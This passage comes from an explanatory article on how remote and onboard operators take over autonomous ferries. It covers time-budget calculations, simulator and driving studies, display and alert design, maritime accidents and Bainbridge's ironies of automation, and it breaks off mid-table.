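The Lavik–Oppedal ferry route in western Norway should eventually test many of these choices. *Fjord1 and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration have signed a contract* (Ferry Shipping News, 2024) reports that the contract runs from 2026 to 2034, lists 23 functions to automate and requires a control centre on land. Later that year, *The Construction of the Autonomous Fjord1 Ferries Has Started* (Ferry Shipping News, 2024) described the four ships as the first that would operate "entirely independently, without human intervention". Staff at a new control centre in Florø would monitor departure, crossing, docking and boarding.

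Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor without its four new ferries* (2026) reported on 28 August that the shipyard in Turkey hadn't delivered any of the four new ferries. The company was to take over the route on 1 September with four older ferries, two of them borrowed from the previous operator's service. Fjord1 expected the new ones during the autumn and planned to introduce them one at a time after testing. It isn't clear whether any has entered service since.

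The new ferries won't sail themselves straight away, even if they arrive on time. The trade website Workboat365 gives 2027 as the date for automatic crossing and docking, and 2028 for autonomous navigation. Automatic crossing and docking would give the ferries roughly what the *Korsvika* already had in 2021, so their navigators will probably begin as the same sort of backup, watching for small boats and taking over when necessary. The bigger change should come in 2028, if the system can then respond to other traffic and people on land take over more of the watching.

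Public announcements don't make clear who would start a takeover then, or whether the captain could overrule the control centre. Takeovers left to someone's judgement matter especially because, according to Ocean Autonomy, the ferry company could face penalties for missing its automation targets. If manual crossings count against those targets, a captain who steers by hand to keep passengers from falling could cost the company money.

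## Working out how much time a takeover needs

IMO's code calls for "ample time" to take over but gives no number. Tommy, the designer who wanted a documented response time, had in mind about ten seconds' warning. Whether that is enough depends on the operator, the ship and what is in its way. A design team can work this out for a particular ship, although some of the numbers it needs are hard to get.

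### Adding up the seconds

A person who takes over has to notice that something needs attention, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and do it. The ship then takes time to slow down or turn. All of this has to fit into the time before the ship reaches the danger:

*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + ship's response < time until the collision*

The time budget is shorter than the time until the collision, because it ends at the last moment when acting still helps. Subtracting the ship's response from both sides gives

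*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time budget*

Either version works, as long as the team counts the ship's response exactly once.

At 18 knots, a ship travels about 9.3 metres in a second, 93 metres in ten seconds, 560 metres in a minute and 1.7 kilometres in three minutes. In Tommy's ten seconds, a ferry as long as the *Korsvika* would move less than its own length, but it would need more distance to stop.

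Suppose a ferry's sensors pick out a drifting log 600 metres ahead, and the ferry needs 150 metres to stop from 12 knots, or 6.2 metres a second. The time budget is

*(600 − 150) / 6.2 = 73 seconds*

As a rough rule, stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so the same ferry needs about 340 metres to stop from 18 knots. The budget is then

*(600 − 340) / 9.3 = 28 seconds*

Increasing the ferry's speed by 50 percent cuts the time the operator has to take over by more than 60 percent. A company that can't make its operators any quicker can therefore give them more time by slowing the ferry where obstacles are common or buying sensors with a longer range.

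The time the operator needs is harder to estimate, because it varies from person to person and from day to day. Averaging the response times of a group of operators hides the longest ones, because response times are usually right-skewed, meaning that most are fairly short and a few are very long.

One common way to describe such times is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The time within which a given share of takeovers will be complete is

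*median × e^(zσ)*

where σ measures the spread, and z is 1.64 for 95 percent of takeovers and 2.33 for 99 percent. If the median is 15 seconds and σ is 0.6, the average is 18 seconds, but the 95th percentile is 40 seconds and the 99th is 61. A team that allowed 20 seconds, slightly more than the average, would find that almost a third of takeovers came too late. With the drifting log, the 73 seconds available at 12 knots would be too short about once in 240 takeovers. The 28 seconds available at 18 knots would be too short about once in seven.

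Which percentile to use depends on what happens when somebody takes over late. The 95th percentile may be good enough if the ferry stops by itself and holds its position, because a late takeover then only delays the ferry. It isn't good enough if the ferry carries on towards the log.

Timing the whole takeover is also better than timing each step and adding up the results. The average times for the steps add up to the average for the whole takeover, but the 95th percentiles generally don't, because someone who is slow to notice an alert may be quick to decide what to do about it.

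### Deadlines at sea

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, propose a similar test for approving autonomous ships. Their "maximum response time" is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. Their "response deadline" is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. For safe operation,

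*response deadline > maximum response time*

This compares the automation's worst case with the operator's worst case, which is more cautious than comparing averages. But a true maximum is hard to establish, because the slowest of fifty test runs probably isn't the slowest response that will ever occur. In practice a team would have to choose a percentile. The maximum response time also ends when the operator is ready to act, so the team has to allow separately for the time the ship takes to respond.

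Rødseth and colleagues estimate that crew need about a minute to respond if they are awake but busy with something else, and about 20 minutes if they are asleep. A ship doing 18 knots covers 11 kilometres in 20 minutes. If another ship is approaching head-on at the same speed, the automation has to detect the danger when they are 22 kilometres apart. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. A 20-minute response time makes no sense on a ferry crossing that lasts 25 minutes.

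They also think that an operator in a remote operations centre very likely needs less than a minute. They base this opinion partly on driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, but acknowledge that working out what is going on around a ship is a different process from doing so in a car.

Their more useful suggestion is that automation should operate only in conditions where it can give enough notice. An ordinary autopilot can safely steer through empty water while the operator does something else. Near other ships it steers the same way, but the operator can leave it alone only if it is connected to a radar that raises the alarm early enough for them to return and respond.

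### How long captains say they need

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* gives figures for takeovers in which the person must first get to the controls. The researchers surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command large ships, about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The researchers treated the ship as an autonomous system from the captain's point of view, because it had been sailing without the captain's help until the call.

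The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes on a routine call. They recalled taking an average of 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency, when they had 10.3 minutes available, and 3.1 minutes in their most stressful one, when they had 8.1.

On average, the captains had about five minutes to spare even on their worst occasions. But a few said they could need as long as 10 minutes in an emergency, and a captain that slow would be almost two minutes late if only 8.1 were available. The time available must have varied too, and was presumably sometimes much shorter than the average. We can't tell from the averages how often captains were too late, because that would require comparing each response with the time available on that occasion.

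Nine of the 47 said they would need five minutes to respond in an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots sails 1.5 nautical miles. The captains' experience had almost no correlation with their stated response time.

These times come from memory, in some cases perhaps years afterwards, and few people count minutes accurately in an emergency. The captains also had to walk to the bridge, which makes three minutes look too long for an operator already at a console in a remote operations centre. But the captains usually found an officer on the bridge who could explain the problem. An operator who takes over from software has no such colleague, so it would be unwise to treat three minutes as an upper limit for remote operators.

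### Twenty seconds or sixty

The most relevant evidence on people already at the controls comes from a simulator study at NTNU, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024). Veitch, Alsos and colleagues asked 32 people, some of them professional navigators and the others regular video game players, to supervise automated ferries and step in when necessary. The researchers varied how long participants watched before anything happened (5 or 30 minutes), how many ferries they supervised (one or three), how much time they had to prevent a collision (20 or 60 seconds), and whether they had a decision support system.

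Participants did worse with three ferries, with less time and without decision support. Watching for half an hour affected their boredom but only slightly affected their performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall, which is a little surprising, although the navigators had never trained for this job either.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed results from what appears to be the same experiment. The simulated ferry was a copy of the *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a canal in Trondheim. When a small boat approached, the ferry automatically slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which the automation couldn't deal with and which would hit the ferry unless the operator took over.

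In half the conditions, the system displayed a warning, which is probably the decision support the other paper refers to. The table shows how many participants took over before the collision.

| Time available and workload | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, one ferry | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds, three ferries | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds, one or three ferries | 100% | 100% |

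Each percentage rests on only a few attempts, because the researchers divided 32 people among many combinations of conditions. The difference between 75 and 100 percent could be one person. The overall pattern is more reliable. If available time made no difference, results this far apart would turn up less than once in 10,000 experiments. The same figure is about 1 in 140 for the warning and 1 in 28 for the workload. But participants with three ferries also had to follow traffic of fifteen boats instead of fewer than ten, so the extra ferries may not be the only reason they did worse.

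"Before the collision" is also a generous standard, since it includes someone who took over with a second to spare. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a stricter one as well. A takeover was adequate only if both boats were still further away than the combined length of the ferry and a boat, which was 15.4 metres. The second boat was doing about 5 knots and would cover that distance in

*15.4 / 2.6 ≈ 6 seconds*

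so an operator with 20 seconds really had about 14. In the researchers' statistical model, 20 percent of takeovers were adequate with 20 seconds available and 69 percent with 60 seconds. This standard may be too strict, because the first boat also had to be 15.4 metres away, and the ferry had stopped specifically to let that boat go past.

These were small boats in a canal, and the ferry was doing only 3 knots, so a minute might not be enough for a large ferry in open water. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites another early experiment, by Shyshova and colleagues, which suggests that people supervising highly automated inland vessels may need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Nobody has shown that ten seconds is enough for a remote operator who has to work out the situation from a screen. A designer in Tommy's position should probably start testing at a minute and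 shorten the warning only if the slowest operators still have time to spare.

The experiment's raw data are public in Veitch's *Dataset for: Human factor influences on supervisory control* (2023). A team could use them to see how widely response times varied, which matters more here than the averages.

### How many ships one person can supervise

The designers in the 2022 interviews couldn't say how many ships one person can look after, and the simulator results suggest there isn't a single number. Participants supervising three ferries always took over before the collision when they had 60 seconds, but never did when they had 20 seconds and no warning. The limit depends on how much time the operator has to take over each ship and whether the ship can detect the problem by itself.

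It also depends on how often two ships need help at once. Suppose each ship needs six minutes of help once in a ten-hour working day, which is 1 percent of the time, and that problems on different ships are unrelated. When one of *n* ships asks for help, the chance that the operator is already busy with another is roughly

*1 − 0.99^(n − 1)*

| Ships per operator | Chance that the operator is busy | How often a ship has to wait |
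|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | Once every 17 days |
| 6 | 5% | Twice a week |
| 10 | 9% | Six times a week |

If a ship needs help while the operator is busy with a six-minute job, it waits three minutes on average. That is much longer than either of the times in the simulator. The takeover time should therefore include this wait as well as the time for noticing and understanding, unless the operator can drop the first job or someone else can take the second. The table is also optimistic, because bad weather affects neighbouring ships at the same time.

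Rødseth and Wennersberg assume an arrangement from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, in which each operator looks after at most six ships and passes complicated problems to colleagues in a back office. Krogness (2026), in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes a newer system with a similar safeguard. The crew on land normally see only the most important information about each ship, but when one needs help, their screens show it in detail. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes responsibility for some of the work.

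This is a sensible plan, but the second crew may know nothing about the ship they receive. Somebody has to decide to call them, and they then need time to understand the ship's situation. A company should time this whole process, since the second crew could easily take longer than an operator who had been following the ship. It could then set the limit at the largest number of ships for which operators still respond in time when another ship already needs help.

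### What driving studies add

Researchers have timed far more takeovers in cars than on ships. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on car takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They report that Zhang and colleagues had earlier analysed 520 cases from the literature and found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a busy one.

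Most of these times are much shorter than the ones for ships, partly because the researchers usually stopped timing at the driver's first deliberate movement, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees. The driver still has to get round the obstacle after that. Studies that recommend a time budget for drivers mostly suggest between 5 and 15 seconds, measured until the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what it can handle. Liang and colleagues compared the recommended budgets with the takeover times in ten of these studies. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds.

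So almost 70 percent of the recommended time was for what happens after the driver starts to steer or brake. Ships respond more slowly than cars, so the share may well be larger for ships. If Tommy had documented only how quickly operators reach for the controls, the figure could have left out most of the time they need.

People also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took over after 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds and after 3.47 seconds when they had 11. So a team that tests operators with 20 seconds' warning can't assume they will respond as fast with 60.

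Liang and colleagues conclude that more warning time helps drivers up to a point, after which performance can get worse, partly because drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm. On a ferry, an alarm for every sailing boat that might cross the route in the next ten minutes would sound throughout a summer afternoon, and most of the boats would turn away by themselves.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep to their lane and control their own speed on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means stopping. It must first give the driver at least ten seconds to respond, except after a severe failure. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in that time.

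Tommy's figure is the same, but the rule's ten seconds serve a different purpose. The car has to keep driving safely while it waits, and has to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, so the driver doesn't have to prevent a crash in that time. A designer can't use the same figure for a ferry that will keep going towards a boat it hasn't detected. The rule may also eventually cover fewer cars. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), from the UN commission that administers the regulation, would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a newer regulation on automated driving.

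### Takeovers that nobody requests

Tommy's ten seconds would start with an alert, but no alert sounds for the small boats that the *Korsvika*'s navigators have to avoid. Rødseth and colleagues allow for automation that can keep a ship safe for a while but can't calculate for how long. With such automation, the operator has to stay near the controls and judge when it is safe to leave them. Their test doesn't help in this case because nobody knows the deadline.

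Noticing can easily become the longest step. If a navigator doing paperwork looks up every 30 seconds, a boat that comes into view just after a look goes unnoticed for almost half a minute. A ferry at 12 knots covers about 185 metres in that time. A team can measure this delay in a simulator by starting the clock when an attentive lookout could first have seen the boat. The delay will depend heavily on what else the navigator has to do, so the test should include the paperwork.

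Rødseth and Wennersberg argue against having an operator continuously watch one ship on which nothing happens most of the time. They would rather let the operator do other things until an alert sounds. That is reasonable only if the automation can detect everything that matters.

Discretionary takeovers often have no deadline. Robin could start steering across the waves now or in two minutes, and a captain with an ambulance aboard knows before leaving the dock that a takeover is needed. For these takeovers, the company needs to know how long the operator will be busy. Suppose each of six ferries needs one 25-minute crossing by hand every day, in addition to its six minutes of help. If one person on land did all the steering, that person would already be busy when almost one in four requests arrived, compared with one in twenty if nobody steered by choice.

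## Showing operators what the automation is doing

An operator who has been able to see what the automation is doing has less to work out when taking over. Human factors researchers call a system transparent if it shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that the word also has a nearly opposite meaning. Some designers of remote-controlled robots call a system transparent if operators don't notice it and feel as if they are handling the distant object directly. A ferry navigator needs the first kind of transparency to judge when to overrule the automation.

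### Watching a colleague work

People who share a control room learn a lot about each other's work without asking. The sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff described this in the early 1990s, after studying control rooms on the London Underground. A controller managed the trains, and an assistant made announcements to passengers. When the controller phoned a driver about a delay, the assistant would overhear, glance at the display of train positions, and start preparing an announcement before anyone asked for one. Controllers also talked through timetable changes aloud, which let their colleagues follow. This is called mutual monitoring, in which each person watches and listens for what the others are attending to while doing their own job.

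If the mate on a ferry's bridge leans forward and stares to the left, the captain will probably look left too. Software gives no such clues unless a designer adds them. Veitch and colleagues therefore advise designers to make the computer's activity more visible and to give it social cues like those that people pick up from each other. For example, a display could show where an image-recognition system is "looking". They based this proposal on their interviews and observations, and didn't build or test it. Pan and Hildre (2020), in *Maritime Design*, had already complained that ship designers largely ignored the social side of operators' work.

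The simplest display would draw a box on the camera picture around every object the software has detected. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest also showing the type of object, the likelihood of a collision, and the courses the software is evaluating. A missing box might be the most useful information, because a navigator who sees a sailing boat through the window but no box around it on the screen knows that the ferry won't avoid it.

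But people are worse at noticing what is missing than what is present, and an operator on land can't check the screen against the view from a window. A box around an object on the screen also conveys less than a colleague's glance. A mate who stares at a buoy has presumably seen the diver's flag on top of it. *Foundation models on the bridge* tested image-reading AI models and found that the 2025 models often missed such a flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy. In those cases, a box labelled "buoy" would have falsely reassured the operator.

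### Always visible, or only when needed

A designer must choose which information stays on the screen and which appears only when something happens. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend pop-up displays, icons and plain numbers for simple, predictable matters. They prefer graphs that are always present for complicated, uncertain situations. On a ferry, the battery level could stay hidden until it falls too low for another crossing, while the surrounding traffic should always be visible.

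The advice comes from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from a total of 21 practitioners, who used drafts of it to assess real products. This was a fair test of whether designers can apply the advice, but it did not test whether operators perform better as a result.

Pop-up information can help only if the software detects the problem. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts because the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its course and speed, and the autopilot followed the estimate for about 34 hours. By then the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* uses the grounding to argue that automation can delay people's chances to discover and recover from an error.

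The receiver had in fact sounded an alarm, but only for about a second. It also displayed small letters that showed it was estimating, and these stayed on its screen throughout. So keeping information visible isn't enough either. On average the error grew by

*17 × 1,852 metres / 34 hours ≈ 930 metres an hour*

or about 15 metres a minute, far too little to notice at a glance. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing a value alongside its past and expected values. A graph of the distance between the satellite position and a position taken from radar should have stayed near zero, and on the *Royal Majesty* it would have climbed steadily whenever land was close enough for a radar position.

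The location of the display also matters. Arvidsson's master's thesis, *Information at Hand*, explores a portable screen that would keep a ferry's navigator informed anywhere on board, without a fixed helm. This would suit a navigator who has other duties, but it would also make it easier for the navigator to be in the wrong part of the ferry when someone has to steer.

### What to put in an alert

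The survey for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* also covered what helped captains understand the situation when they were called to the bridge. Thirty-seven captains rated the handover from the officer on watch, and the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment, during the most stressful such call of their careers.

| Source of information | Effective | Partly effective | Ineffective |
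|---|---|---|---|
| The officer on watch | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Bridge alarms and messages | 18 | 8 | 11 |

Seventy-three percent of captains called the officer's handover effective, but only 49 percent said so of the alarms. These are opinions about remembered events on conventional ships. The comparison is also a little unfair to the alarms, partly because an officer can answer questions. An alarm may also have done its job by making the officer call the captain, who then learned the details from the officer.

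An operator who takes over from software may have nobody to ask, so the alert has to contain what the officer would have said. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe some of the evidence for including the reason, which comes from experiments with licensed nuclear power station operators. The operators reported better situation awareness when a spoken message said which equipment had failed and why. The researchers found no such benefit in another experiment, where the system reported only what had failed. However, the operators were rating their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn that such ratings may measure confidence instead.

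When the ferry finds a log in its way, an operator who sees only "OBSTACLE DETECTED" has to find out almost everything else. A better alert would be "Log ahead, 600 metres. Ferry stopping. Steer round it or wait." This gives the problem, the ferry's response and the operator's options. The screen should also show which ferry it is and when the software first detected the log, since the operator may have been busy with another ship.

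Operators also need to tell alerts apart. Jalaeian and colleagues suggest giving each important signal its own sound and using more than one sense, so that signals don't drown each other out. Designers could start with the docking alarms on the automated car ferries. Some captains deliberately let two or three alarms pass, and could lose count. If the last alarm before the ferry stops itself had a different sound, a captain would know that no more were coming.

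### Porathe's quick-orientation display

A short alert can't cover everything an operator on land needs to know about a ship they haven't looked at for an hour. Porathe, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", a window that opens by itself when the ship's software calls for help. It has three parts:

- an update on the immediate situation, with everything the operator needs for decisions over the next one to ten minutes and nothing else
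- the software's interpretation of the situation and what it intends to do
- simple controls for choosing a different action

A timer shows how long the operator has left to decide. If it runs out, the ship takes the action already described on the display.

Suppose another ship approaches from the right, and the collision rules require the automated ship to give way. The display draws a solid green line that turns right and passes behind the other ship, and the number 98 shows how certain the software is. Dashed green lines mark other courses that the rules allow, and yellow and red lines mark courses that break them. The operator can click on a different line or, as a last resort, grab the joystick and press "manual".

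The ship begins the manoeuvre without waiting for the operator. Porathe has in mind the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to pilots who then struggled to make sense of their instruments. Porathe argues that a ship's software should always be carrying out a plan, and that people should be free to overrule it. The software should make any split-second decisions. This display is for decisions that take at least a minute, so Tommy's ten seconds' warning would be too short for it.

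The designer has to set the timer to run out while the ferry can still stop. At 12 knots, the ferry would reach the log in 97 seconds, but the operator has only 73 seconds to act because the ferry needs room to stop. A timer that counted down to the collision would overstate the available time by 24 seconds and encourage a careful operator to use them.

Porathe also suggests running a copy of the ship's decision-making software on land, with the same data. If the connection failed, the copy could keep predicting the ship's movements for a short while, so the operator's screens wouldn't go blank. This is useful only if the screen makes very clear that it is showing a prediction. Otherwise, like the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, the operator would be watching an estimate that looked like a measurement.

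All this is only a concept. Because of the pandemic, Porathe worked from a desk and consulted no operators. The display also depends on a correct diagnosis. If the software misdiagnoses the problem, the operator loses time on irrelevant information, and if it misses the problem, the window never opens. The display therefore wouldn't help with the small boats that the *Korsvika*'s automation can't detect. The navigators there need something to look at before any alarm sounds, which is an argument for combining this display with one that is always on.

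### Five people and a diver's flag

*Foundation models on the bridge* reports a small trial of a similar idea on a five-metre experimental vessel in a Norwegian harbour. Five people each played a captain on land responsible for ten ferries. The vessel met a buoy carrying a diver's flag, which warns that people may be under the water. An AI model that can interpret pictures chose a cautious path and wrote a short explanation, and the vessel began to follow the path. The participant then came to the controls, worked out what was happening, took over with a joystick and steered to the nearest dock.

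All five recognised the problem at least partly and took over without a collision. But several couldn't tell whether the automation was already steering or only making a suggestion. They also had to divide their attention between an upper screen, with the camera picture and the explanation, and a lower one with the map. People who concentrated on the camera tended to miss the map's markings, which showed where the vessel was heading and how long ago the software had detected the flag. They asked for the predicted path to appear in the camera picture.

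Participants also found the explanations too long. One explanation from the trial was about 50 words long and included the advice "keep well clear and slow; avoid starboard approach near buoy". At 240 words a minute, the whole explanation takes about 12 seconds to read. In the NTNU simulator experiment, some operators had only 20 seconds to prevent a collision.

Five people are enough to find faults in a screen but not to measure how common those faults are. The participants were recruited internally, three had never driven a boat, and the study tested only one scenario. A researcher set off the alert by hand. Nobody tested a shorter explanation or a single-screen layout, so both remain suggestions. An experienced captain might have coped better with the two screens, or might have been more troubled by not knowing who was steering.

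### Who is steering?

The confusion about control is more serious than the others, as in an incident aboard the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* in August 2017. As the ship approached Singapore, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to manage both the steering and the engines, and ordered a sailor at the next console to take the engines. The crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman, whose wheel no longer had any effect, reported that the ship had lost steering.

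The destroyer could still be steered, but control had moved to the next console, and the sailor there didn't know. The transfer had also unlinked the throttles, so when the crew tried to slow down, they at first reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts. This helped turn the destroyer into the path of a tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman reported a loss of steering, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died.

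In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) attribute the accident to poor training and to touchscreens that hid the steering and throttle controls in menus. That explains how the crew made the wrong transfer, but levers alone wouldn't have revealed it, because a wheel or lever can move freely while connected to nothing. Each console needed a large, always-visible indicator of what it controlled, and the person receiving control should have had to accept each part of it.

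The *Korsvika*'s officers already do something like this when they tell each other whether Betty is taking care of the ship, and a screen should show that at least as clearly.

A plain AUTO or MANUAL sign may not be accurate enough, because some systems blend the two. The experimental craft in the diver's flag trial combines the automation's command with the operator's:

*thruster command = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick*

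The variable α sets how much the automation and the joystick each contribute. When α is 0, the automation's command counts in full and the joystick's counts for half. As the operator moves the joystick, α rises to 1, where only the joystick counts; halfway there, the automation still contributes half of its command. If the operator stops using the joystick for long enough, α falls again and the automation takes back control, which an operator who let go to think may not expect. The display should therefore show the changeover in both directions and warn the operator before control returns to the automation.

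### Physical and on-screen controls

On the *Korsvika*, the thruster handles move by themselves when the automation is on, a feature that many newer control rooms lack. The navigator can see or feel the commands the automation is sending to the thrusters, and the handles are already in roughly the right place when someone takes over. Goedicke and colleagues call controls like this "physically stateful interfaces" and compare them with the motorized sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk.

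Goedicke and colleagues propose several button designs, including one that pops out when the computer finishes a task and one that resists pressing when it would be unsafe. On a ferry, the AUTO CROSS button could stiffen when the wind is above the system's limit. The MANUAL button should never resist, because the software's safety assessment may be what has failed. The researchers have made early prototypes but have not yet shown that operators perform better with them.

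Moving handles show what the automation has commanded, but not whether the thruster has responded. The valve light at Three Mile Island likewise showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. A separate reading of the actual thrust should therefore sit next to the handle.

Unlike handles, screens can show a predicted path, and they are easier to change. A control room responsible for six different ships would also struggle to fit six full sets of handles within reach. The best arrangement is probably a screen for understanding the situation and physical controls for acting on it, in the same places on every ship. According to *Human-Machine Interaction Challenges for Bridge Operations* (2023), an analysis of 192 marine accidents and incidents reported in Canada found that poor interface design and non-standard layouts were prominent contributing factors.

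Automation can also inform operators through touch. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on partly automated cars in which vibrations against the body directed people's attention better than sounds or lights. A vibrating chair might alert a ship's navigator who is looking out of the window, but its vibration would have to feel different from that of the engines.

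### Does more information help?

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more than 1,500 papers and found 17 suitable experiments that compared more and less transparent automation. The results depended largely on the participants' tasks.

In six of the experiments, participants judged the computer's proposals, such as which drone to send to search an area. Transparency helped them accept good proposals and reject bad ones in three of these experiments, and it didn't make their decisions worse in any. In five others, participants supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, the task closest to a ferry navigator's job. Transparency had a moderate benefit overall in these. In the remaining six, participants only watched, and the results showed no clear pattern.

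Only two of the 17 experiments found signs that more information meant more work. In one, people looked at the displays for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. It also matters where the information appears. In two of the experiments with nuclear operators, the researchers mostly added it to the displays the operators already used, next to the equipment concerned. The operators found the work easier, responded faster and noticed more faults. In a third, software ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. Operators noticed fewer faults with these screens than without them.

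The separate screens may have drawn attention away from the plant. The third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the screens may not be the whole reason. Still, that explanation fits what the five people in the harbour said about their two displays. A designer should first try to add new information to the radar or camera picture that the navigator already watches.

Giving people information suited to their role also helps. Rodica Mihai of the Norwegian research institute NORCE told Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, that people running a drilling operation need to know what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while those in more supervisory roles must understand its limits. On the Lavik–Oppedal route, the captain might get a detailed traffic picture, and the control room a clear list of what each ferry can't detect.

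A more worrying objection is that an explanation can make people trust the automation more without helping them judge it. In one of the 17 experiments, airline pilots assessed a computer's suggestions for where to land diverted aircraft. When the computer showed more of its reasoning, the pilots checked its plans less. Checking less saves time if the plans are good. But suppose five plans in every hundred are wrong and checking always reveals the mistake. A pilot who checks 80 at random will miss one bad plan on average, while one who checks 50 will miss two or three.

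The review doesn't show how large this problem is, because van de Merwe and colleagues didn't examine trust. Also, 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, who may be more easily persuaded than a captain. The few that used experts recruited nuclear operators, airline pilots and car drivers, but no ship's officers.

Designers can reduce the risk by showing when the automation is likely to be wrong. One article reviewed by Saghafian and colleagues suggests that operators should be able to find out why a system chose one action over another, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how to correct its errors. A certainty figure such as Porathe's 98 helps only if the software is correct about 98 times out of 100 when it shows that figure. Even then, the figure gives no information about a boat the sensors have missed.

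### What a better display can't provide

Saghafian and colleagues treat transparency as only one part of human oversight. The operator also needs the authority and ability to step in. Gunhild Sætren, a professor who works on safety in the Arctic, makes the same point in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, and adds that people need enough time. For example, a captain who can see why the ferry is rolling still can't do much about it if the company penalises manual crossings.

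There is also no reason to expect a display to restore the feeling of steering. Ueda and colleagues' joystick experiments suggest that this feeling depends on doing at least a little of the steering. Seeing every calculation would keep the "button-pressers" whom Veitch and colleagues described better informed, but it would not give them that feeling.

Lack of practice is the most urgent problem. If Magnus had to make an ambulance run, a good display could show him the ambulance's arrival time, the wind, the current and the best line to the dock, but he would still have to bring the ferry in after so long without steering.

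## Keeping operators able to take over

A navigator who has hardly steered for a year and a half may still have to take over at short notice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before there were automatic ferries. She argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder for the person who still has to do it. She wrote mostly about industrial plants, but her argument applies wherever a machine does most of the work and a person takes over when it can't continue.

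### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as slow and unreliable try to replace them. They automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with each other and may not suit a person particularly well. On the *Korsvika*, the automation follows a fixed route, while the navigators deal with holidaymakers in small boats.

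The operator also has to watch the automation for failures, which are rare. Bainbridge points to laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making the operator write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the company bought the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily judge those decisions.

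Meanwhile, the operator's skill fades. An experienced plant operator makes few adjustments and brings the process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge thought people are especially likely to lose the finer judgement of when and how strongly to act.

Suppose a ferry is 10 degrees off its heading and each correction turns it by K times the error. The remaining error is

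*new error = (1 − K) × old error*

If a practised navigator's K is 0.8, the error falls to 2 degrees and then to 0.4. If an unpractised navigator steers too hard, so that K is 1.8, the ferry ends up 8 degrees off course on the other side, then 6.4 degrees off on the original side, then 5.1 degrees off on the other side again. Real ships also respond with a delay, which makes it easier to overcorrect. As Bainbridge notes, someone in this position may struggle to tell whether their own actions or a system fault is causing the trouble.

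Operators usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. But they have had little practice, and correcting their own mistakes adds to their workload. Better automation makes this problem worse because takeovers become rarer. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

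This conclusion assumes that people take over only when something is wrong. A navigator who steers across the waves for passengers' comfort gets practice in rough weather even though the automation is working well. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators ran the process manually on night shifts when no managers were present. She mentions it to show how much skill matters to people, but the manual shifts must also have kept those operators in practice.

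Her argument combines three problems that need different remedies, and an operator can have any one of them without the others.

| Problem | Example on a ferry | What can help |
|---|---|---|
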